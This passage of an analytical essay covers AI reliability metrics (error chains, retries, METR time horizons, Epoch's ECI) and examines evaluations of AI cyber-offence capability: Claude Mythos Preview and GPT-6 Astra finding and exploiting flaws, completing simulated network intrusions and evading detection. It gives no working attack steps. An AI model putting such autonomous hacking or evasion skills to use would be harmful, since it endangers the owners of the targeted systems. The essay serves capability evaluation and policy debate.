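This arithmetic explains Wunderlich's worry about business processes with many steps. An error rate too low to notice in conversation can ruin a long job. To finish 50 steps 80% of the time, a model must fail no more than about one step in 225. For a 99% success rate, the limit is about one in 5,000.

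A lasting weakness does more damage than occasional slips if the agent can't work around it. If one of the 50 steps required counting of the kind tested in *HumanSightBench*, where the best score was 27.5%, the chance of finishing would drop from 61% to at most 17%. If no step did, or if the agent could get the number from a text file, the weakness would make no difference. This is the non-compensatory case again, and the only way to tell whether a task belongs to it is to examine the steps.

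### Ten tries at one task

Other tasks need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A model that fails four times out of five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 21. It can therefore be very capable when used by someone who can keep trying.

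### When failures come together

Both formulas assume independence, and correlated errors affect them in opposite ways. In the 50-step chain, the average error rate is still 1% if the model fails 0.2% of steps in nine tasks out of ten and 8.2% in the tenth. But the chance of finishing a task rises from 61% to 82%, because most of the errors fall in tasks that would have failed anyway.

Retries help less when a model's errors are concentrated in particular tasks. If a model has a 20% success rate because it always solves a fifth of tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only a fifth with ten attempts at each.

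Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks a GPT-5 agent solved about half the time overall, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, ten attempts would have solved 99.9% of the tasks. If the agent can never solve the third it always failed, no number of attempts could solve more than about 67%. The real limit may be a little higher, because METR usually runs an agent six times per task, and an agent that fails six times might succeed on the seventh.

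### Checks, repairs and the price of failing

Whether a task is more like the chain or the retries depends partly on whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. Ten attempts at a program are useful if a test shows which version works, but a patient who gets ten conflicting answers to a medical question may be no better off than with one.

When people have no way to check a model's answers, they can take the most common one, but this helps only if the model is right more often than wrong. If it is right 70% of the time and its answers are independent, a majority of 11 answers is right 92% of the time. Under one set of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 30% of the time. A majority vote over 11 independent answers would lower that to 8%.

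Reliability on a long task also depends on whether errors can be detected and undone. Suppose the agent in the 50-step task can detect a failed step, reverse it and try once more. It still fails 1% of its attempts, but the chance of failing a step twice is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so its chance of finishing the task rises from 61% to 99.5%. If the check catches only 90% of errors, the chance of finishing is still about 95%.

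Finally, a failed attempt may have a price. Sometimes it is only computing time, and a model with a 20% success rate needs five attempts on average. In other cases a failure can end the whole effort, for example when it sets off an alarm. If each failure has a chance *r* of doing so, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{q}{q+r(1-q)}$$

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (*q*), an intruder who can fail without raising the alarm will eventually get in. The chance of getting in falls to 50% if a quarter of failures raise the alarm (*r* = 25%), and to 20% if all of them do. In a test without defenders, *r* is zero because no failure can raise the alarm.

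### A job that rare slips rule out

A hospital might use a model to copy drug doses from doctors' notes into the pharmacy's ordering system. If the model got 99.9% of orders right, that would be an excellent score on most benchmarks. But with 2,000 orders a day, it would enter two wrong doses a day on average, and a misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten.

All three conditions are unfavourable here. A wrong dose looks much like a right one, nobody can take back a drug once it is swallowed, and a failure may kill the patient. Success at difficult diagnoses would not make up for these problems. If the hospital's existing procedure lets through one serious error in 50,000 orders, the model is 50 times worse, and the sceptic is right to reject it for its simple mistakes.

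A pharmacist could check every order against the notes, but that might take nearly as long as copying the orders. Checking only the complicated orders would be risky, because the model may make mistakes on orders that people find easy. It would also be hard to show that a better model was good enough. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it matched a rate of one serious error in 50,000 would take about 150,000 trials without a serious error, far more than an ordinary benchmark contains.

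The hospital's reasons for objecting to the model in this job are not evidence against the model's ability to find a bug in a program or a security hole in a network, where it can test its result and try again.

### Half the time or four times in five

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks depends on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

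To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time that people need for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

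A model's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart. When GPT-5 came out, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The threshold can also change how models rank. At 50%, xAI's Grok 4 was ahead of OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes to o3's 92, but at 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 held the record before GPT-5, at 20 minutes.

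GPT-5's two figures imply that each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.57. Extending the curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the estimate shows how a model can be impressive on two-hour tasks and too unreliable for work like the hospital's.

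We can also test the chain formula against the fitted curve. If tasks were chains of independent, equally risky steps, and longer tasks just had more steps, a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 25. It would succeed on 6% of nine-hour tasks, whereas the fitted curve gives 24%. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the formula predicts. This makes sense if some short tasks contain something the model can't do and some long ones contain nothing difficult for it.

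The latest figures are much higher. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and describes a January forecast of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covers the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. It cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

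If a work week means 40 hours at 50% reliability, and if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be a little over seven hours. The ratio may well have changed. If it is stable, the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizon but not its growth rate, and METR does find very similar trends at 50% and 80%. At the current pace, models would reach a given horizon at 80% reliability about nine months after reaching it at 50%.

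The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because long tasks are scarce and their human times are often guesses. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

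The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with IRT and a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

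Ordinary work gives the sceptic better evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents' performance inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same OpenAI data to compare horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's results to the best models of September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The ratio is 33 when Naam uses the same models for both figures.

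Much of the contrast between "nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks" and "12 minutes" comes from the threshold. Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from ECI scores; METR did not measure it. Naam also lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. If more than a fifth of the tasks at some length are impossible as set, no agent can reach 80% at that length. A lapse rate above 20% would have the same effect.

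Even so, a 33-fold gap is hard to explain by method alone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found worse results on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Poor judgement could explain that result just as well as small slips could, but either way, a long time horizon on checkable tasks did not make the models dependable at this work.

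## Measured gains in cyber offence and the doubts about them

Attempts to break into a network are easier to score than most office work, because an attack either succeeds or fails. The fullest public argument over tests of hacking concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and software projects so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

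Some observers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of two skills that people often confuse.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what it shouldn't. Finding one might mean searching thousands of lines of code for a single mistake. An exploit is a way to use the flaw, and developing one is separate work. It can take great skill to gain control of a machine through a bug that normally just crashes a program. A full attack needs both a vulnerability and an exploit, but attackers can skip the search if they use a flaw that somebody else has published. Security specialists call a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about a zero-day.

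Most cyber benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, typically a known one that is described to it. A higher score is therefore good evidence that the model is better at developing exploits, but weak evidence that it is better at finding flaws.

### How Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI built a separate index for cyber, the Cyber ECI, because its general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks. Both use the same S-shaped formula. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current version. Epoch AI first fits the formula to its general benchmarks and 34 cyber benchmarks together, which gives every benchmark a difficulty and a slope on a common scale. It then holds those values fixed and finds, for each model, the capability value that best predicts the model's scores on the cyber benchmarks alone.

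Suppose two cyber benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 130, both with a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 50% on the harder one and 88% on the easier one gets a Cyber ECI of 150, because that value predicts both scores. If it scored 73% on the easier one instead, that score alone would give 140, and the fitted value would be between 140 and 150.

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the calculation 2,000 times on random resamples of the data and reports the range of the middle 90% of results. The method can detect a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether models are improving faster at hacking than at maths, because Epoch AI scales every subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

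The June analysis used an earlier version with about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The evidence for a jump is therefore fairly strong, but its size is uncertain.

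The index also has some weak points. It counts a set of hacking puzzles from the AI Security Institute (AISI) as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty, although the levels probably measure much the same thing. Another benchmark, SCONE-Bench, is Anthropic's own. Mythos Preview scored 100% on it, and models get eight tries at each task but only one on most of the other benchmarks. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score for some benchmarks. ExploitGym includes flaws that probably nobody could fully exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, based on an estimate from the benchmark's makers. Epoch AI found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

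### AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, so its results are a useful check on the companies' claims. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

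AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months, or a little under threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

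AISI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was, because the six longest tasks were too easy to show where it would start to fail. The model solved all six every time, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its simulated networks. Few of the tasks had measured human times, so even the earlier time horizons depend partly on experts' guesses.

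### Two versions of one model

Some well-informed people said in the spring that the alarm over Mythos Preview was overdone, because GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking and had come out without causing a catastrophe. AISI's results supported the comparison. The Decoder reported that both models completed around 22 steps of The Last Ones.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a stronger version, and AISI's results for that version came out in May.

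| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | Cooling Tower, completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial site. Its two versions had the same name, so even a careful person in this dispute could reach the wrong conclusion.

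These counts are small, though. If the later version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, their nine successes in 20 combined attempts would still split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The case that the later version was better depends more on the other benchmarks in the Cyber ECI.

Several of the benchmarks people first used to compare the models were also close to saturation. Suppose one model's ability is two units higher than another's on the Rasch scale. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, the weaker model scores 50% and the stronger one 88%. On a benchmark four units easier, they score 98.2% and 99.8%, and a reader would reasonably call them equal. Epoch AI could see a gap in June partly because harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, had come out since the first comparisons.

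### Was the gain incremental?

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the best-known sceptical argument in April, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that models had been exploiting flaws since GPT-4 and that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500. On a well-known benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. To Newport, this looked like "solid incremental progress" rather than a nightmarish leap.

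Newport used scores on the CyberGym benchmark to judge how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 items, the model gets a description of an old flaw and has to crash the program by triggering it. Since the model is told about the flaw, the scores can't show much about how well it finds flaws.

A rise of 16.5 percentage points can be small or large depending on where it starts. On the logistic scale, a score of *s* becomes ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the logarithm of the odds of success. For the two models this gives

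$$\ln\frac{0.831}{0.169} - \ln\frac{0.666}{0.334} = 1.59 - 0.69 = 0.90$$

The odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.5, and the share of failures halved. The same 16.5-point rise from 50% would have increased the log-odds by 0.69.

However, Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague for any model to be sure of triggering the right flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. This changes the formula to ln(*s*/(0.95 − *s*)) and makes the gain larger. Anthropic later reported a score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gain smaller.

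| Score for Opus 4.6 | Highest possible score | Gain on the logistic scale | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.6% | 100% | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 66.6% | 95% | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 74% | 100% | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 74% | 95% | 0.68 | 2.0 |

Revising the older model's score removed almost half of the original gap in percentage points. With this many items, chance could move either score by only about 2 points, so the choice of score affects the gap much more than chance does. If Mythos Preview would also have scored higher on a retest, the last two rows understate its gain.

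The table shows that Newport's subtraction isn't a good measure of progress, but it can't show whether the gain was incremental. To judge that, we need to know how fast models usually improve and how steeply CyberGym scores rise with capability. If CyberGym's slope were 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the smallest gain in the table would equal 2.6 ECI points, or about two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If the slope were 0.08, like WeirdML's, the largest gain would equal 13.6 points, or almost a year of progress.

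Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 in February, about two months before it announced Mythos Preview. So the same pair of scores is compatible with a model that arrived on schedule or one that arrived most of a year early.

The calculation also becomes unreliable near the ceiling. Epoch AI suspects that the true maximum is below 95%. If it were 85%, the gain from 74% would be about 1.9, almost three times the gain with a 95% ceiling. A benchmark this close to saturation can't show how large the jump was, which is a good reason to rely on harder ones. Mythos Preview improved most on those, including ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks.

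Newport also recommended discounting nearly everything AI companies claim until somebody checks it. That advice is sensible, but it also applies to the 66.6% and 83.1% figures, which both came from Anthropic.

### Two bugs in Firefox

A more damaging objection concerns one of Anthropic's most quoted results. Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for a test version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of attempts. The security company Intel 471 reports 181 successes for Mythos Preview and two for Opus 4.6 over several hundred attempts.

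The test version lacked some of Firefox's important defences. Mythos Preview also almost always relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

The independence problem applies here too. The 181 successes are close to repeated correct answers on two hard items, so they don't show that Mythos Preview could exploit 72% of the bugs it might meet. Nor is 72% the model's chance of breaking into Firefox, because the successes relied largely on two bugs and the test lacked defences.

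Excluding the two bugs greatly reduces the gain on this test, but 4.4% is probably still a real improvement. A rate of 72% implies about 250 attempts by Mythos Preview, and if Opus 4.6 had as many, it succeeded 0.8% of the time. The odds of success were then about 320 times higher for Mythos Preview with the two bugs and almost 6 times higher without them. The second comparison is biased against Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 had the two bugs available, but it also depends on only two successes by Opus 4.6. At a 4.4% success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have nearly a 90% chance of at least one exploit.

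### More bugs or more searching?

The evidence for gains in finding software flaws is weaker. Organisations publish flaws in their software as numbered entries, called CVEs, in a public catalogue. Epoch AI counted the serious CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April and 262% more in May than the 2025 level. Epoch AI (2026) later put the June figure at around 1,550, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

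These counts are noisy, partly because organisations report differently. For example, Linux began assigning CVEs to thousands of small fixes in 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). But a change in reporting practices would have to be very large and well timed to produce the whole spike.

More spending is a better alternative explanation. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to the money spent looking for them, 3.6 times the spending would produce the same spike with no improvement in the models. Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Separating the two explanations would require giving an old and a new model the same code and budget, then counting the confirmed flaws. Epoch AI found no public test like this, so it concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear.

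The Firefox results come closest to a direct comparison of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But according to Intel 471, Opus 4.6 had identified 112 issues in Firefox in two weeks, only 22 of which received CVE numbers. The 271 vulnerabilities are about 12 times the 22 issues with CVE numbers, but less than 2.5 times all 112. The models also searched different versions of the browser, perhaps with different budgets.

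Raw totals are even less informative. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that only 1,726 of the 23,019 candidates had been confirmed by 22 May, and 97 fixed. Most of the rest may not have been checked yet, so these figures don't show how many candidates were real flaws or whether the model was usually wrong.

The case of curl supports the sceptics. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and its code is among the most thoroughly checked anywhere. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI also counts four false alarms. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

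Stenberg may be right, but curl is a poor place to compare Mythos Preview with earlier tools. If those tools had already found nearly everything, even a perfect searcher would have found little more. The result is good evidence that older AI tools could find most of what was there, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would compare with them on code that nobody had searched.

Sceptics also cite an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which small, cheap models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Newport lists this result twice, once from AISLE's Stanislav Fort and once from the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commented beneath the article that both described the same experiment.

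Recognising a flaw under those conditions is much easier than finding it. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, a model that spots the faulty one 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false alarms. A second model that spots it equally often but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will produce about 10. The two models would look equally good if a tester showed them only the faulty function, but a person with a day to check their reports could use only the second.

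Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both come partly from its skill at building exploits, since a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real.

### The need for skilled people

Companies that tried the new models in the spring reported that the models worked best with an expert in charge. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the network company Cisco warns that models make fluent, plausible claims about flaws but are wrong so often that their output is worthless until someone reviews it. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but about 30% of the reports were false alarms. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found Mythos Preview excellent at reading source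 code but not as good at confirming that an exploit would work.

This limits what the counts of discovered flaws show about the models, because some of the credit belongs to the people who chose where to look and threw out the mistakes. The need for this human work is less of an obstacle to skilled attackers because, as Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios, they are good at understanding how attacks work. An attacker can also try an exploit to see whether it works, while a defender with hundreds of reports has to decide which ones to act on.

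The need for direction therefore matters most to the fear that Mythos-like models will turn complete beginners into capable hackers. The spring reports gave little support for that fear. On AISI's simulated networks, however, models worked without human help once testers had given them a goal and network access.

### The models of late 2026

Tests of later models answer some of these doubts. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real, current software and devices with no planted flaws, so the model may have to find a new flaw and then exploit it.

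| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed, and its successful runs would have been much cheaper at the same price per token. Because both models attacked the same targets, this is closer to the fixed-budget comparison that was missing for Mythos Preview, although some challenges involved known flaws. The results suggest that at least one later model got better at finding flaws, and that the improvement did not come only from spending more on searching.

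The difficulty labels are a poor guide to the models' performance. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Even specialists who design hacking tests can't reliably predict which tasks will be easy for a model, so an outsider is unlikely to predict it from a car wash puzzle.

Scores on exploit benchmarks have also kept rising. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the model before it, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev. The benchmark was one of the new ones that showed Mythos Preview's lead in June, and it was saturated by September.

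Zero Energy addresses another complaint about the earlier simulated networks, that their builders had put in a way to win. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its networks before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so it's unclear how Anthropic's or Google's newest would do.

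Cheaper models tend to gain the same abilities later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the Cyber ECI to compare the best closed models with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. Safeguards and restricted access can therefore delay attackers, but perhaps not for long.

### Defended targets

None of this shows that a model can beat defenders who are watching. OpenAI says both Astra models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view. Irregular, however, reports that Astra could not successfully attack *fully*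 hardened targets.

The two statements can both be true, because "hardened" covers a wide range. Zero Energy followed many good security practices but had nobody responding to alarms. Irregular's separate tests suggest less progress in evasion, which means avoiding detection. Sol succeeded 51% of the time and Astra 52%, while Astra reached 100% in the other two areas that Irregular tested in this way.

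David Slater of the security company Armadin said in July that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), which quotes Slater, also reports that Armadin had found public cyber benchmarks useless by late 2025 because its agents had become too capable for them. Slater has a commercial interest in selling tests, and Zero Energy and FrontierCyber have since come closer to real conditions. But the gap he described has not closed, and it is the strongest remaining reason for doubt about what the cyber results mean in practice.

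Evidence from real attacks doesn't settle the matter. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that criminals were using AI for phishing messages and some attacks, but that zero-day use had not visibly increased. Sanabria argues that criminals have little reason to look for new flaws because ones that are years old still work well enough. If so, the lack of an increase reflects criminals' incentives more than the models' abilities.

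### Doubts that don't need a silly mistake

All of these objections concern validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. They would be just as strong against a model that had never said anything foolish. If OpenAI fixed Astra's counting, the two Firefox bugs would still account for most of the 72%, Glasswing would still have paid for much of the rise in published flaws, and Zero Energy would still have had no defenders.

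The car wash answer, in turn, doesn't help anyone decide between a ceiling of 95% and one of 85%, or between better models and bigger budgets. Someone who starts from that answer may agree with Stenberg about curl, but they need his evidence to justify that view.

Failures at hacking itself do bear directly on the claim. Cisco's plausible but false reports are mistakes in the skill that Anthropic advertised, and they justify doubt about any unchecked count of flaws. GPT-6 Astra's most relevant failures are on the Elite challenges, none of which it solved, and in its attempts at evasion, where it failed almost half the time and did no better than the previous model.

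## How to report capability alongside failures

Someone who has watched GPT-6 Astra miscount the boxes in a photograph may remember that failure when they read an announcement about its hacking. If the announcement doesn't mention the failure, they may rely on the sceptic's five premises. A better announcement gives them the facts they need to check each premise.

### What a capability claim should include

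| Practice | Premise it helps readers check |
|---|---|
| Name the exact model, version, settings and test date | Premise 4: the system that failed is the one researchers measured |
| Give scores by domain, with intervals, beside any overall score | Premise 3: one ability governs both the easy task and the hard one |
| Give success rates at more than one threshold, and the number of attempts | Premise 5, first half: one failure shows a standing weakness |
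| Show hard tasks the model passes beside human-easy tasks it fails | Premise 2: a task that is easy for people is easy for the model |
| Say what a known failure does and doesn't imply for the claimed capability | Premise 5, second half: the weakness would also spoil harder work |
| Say what result would lower the estimate | Premise 1: failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability |

A model's name is often not enough to identify what someone tested. In data published by Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, with a large reasoning budget and 36% without it. Both entries have the same model name, so a report needs to give the reasoning budget too.

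The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 94% of the time, but will succeed in all three only 22% of the time. An enthusiast could report the first figure and a sceptic the second. *HumanSightBench* allowed three attempts, which makes its low scores on counting tasks more damaging. But the same rule would overstate a model's ability on a hacking test if one failure would alert the defenders.

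Developers also need a way to choose which failures to show, since the silliest ones may be rare. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among questions that fit the pattern. Both matter because a broad pattern such as "complex problems" might cover most of a model's errors but include so many correct answers that the warning is useless, while a single trick question might have a high error ratio but cover almost none of the errors.

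Stringham and colleagues treat a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning that the model gets at least one in three such questions wrong. On a set of school maths problems, only one type of problem met this standard for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Five types met it for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The best model scored 27.5% on counting in *HumanSightBench*, so every model has an error ratio of at least 2.6 there, and counting of that kind clearly belongs on a list of known failures.

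The last practice works best if testers follow it before they see the results. Suppose they will give ten new hard items to the candidate from the earlier worked example, who is either strong or weak. Assuming no guessing or lapses, five or more successes would favour "strong" by at least 23 to 1, and three or fewer would favour "weak" by at least 17 to 1. Four would leave the odds almost even. If the testers publish these thresholds beforehand, they will find it hard to explain away a score of three.

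### Turning an index value into expected scores

Few readers know what an ECI of 150 means, so Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into the score it would expect on each benchmark. The scores behind the curves also help, because they give readers a much better idea of what changed between two models than the difference in ECI does. The original GPT-4, with an ECI of about 126, scored 92% on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath.

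However, models with similar ECI values can score very differently on the same benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano both had an ECI of 139.2 at particular settings, but they scored 58% and 74% on OTIS Mock AIME. Nine models with ECI values within two points of each other scored from 9% to 58%. An expected score from the curves is therefore a poor substitute for a measured one. The curves also cover only the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, so they can't reveal a weakness that none of those benchmarks tests.

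Another limitation is that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across the settings that testers tried, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. The curves therefore describe a model at its best settings, not its default ones.

Domain-specific indices show better than a general index that a model's abilities are uneven. In Epoch AI's example, a model has a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155. It does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. To get a domain index, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain, which sensibly guards against saturation.

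As with the Cyber ECI, the way Epoch AI scales these indices hides which domain is improving fastest. Suppose that in a year the best models' general ECI rises from 150 to 164, while their scores rise from 50% to 75% on a maths benchmark and from 50% to 95% on a cyber benchmark. Fitting these results gives a slope of about 0.08 for the maths benchmark and 0.21 for the cyber one. When we use those slopes to convert the scores back into index values, both domains rise by 14 points, because the steeper slope cancels out the faster progress in cyber.

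A policymaker who wants to know whether models are improving faster at hacking than at maths therefore needs other evidence, such as time horizons. The domain index can still show whether a model is unusually good at hacking for its general ability.

### Model cards and capability profiles

The obvious place to list failures is the model card, a structured summary that a developer publishes with a model. It is supposed to cover intended uses, test conditions, performance and limitations, but *MetaGAI* (2026) reports that a large study found the evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or incomplete.

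*Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular model cards on Hugging Face and found that 12 had text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. That count may overstate how many cards report failures, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a card can mention misuse without naming any task that the model fails. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, found that developers mostly emphasise capabilities and reliability. Disclosure may also be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models.

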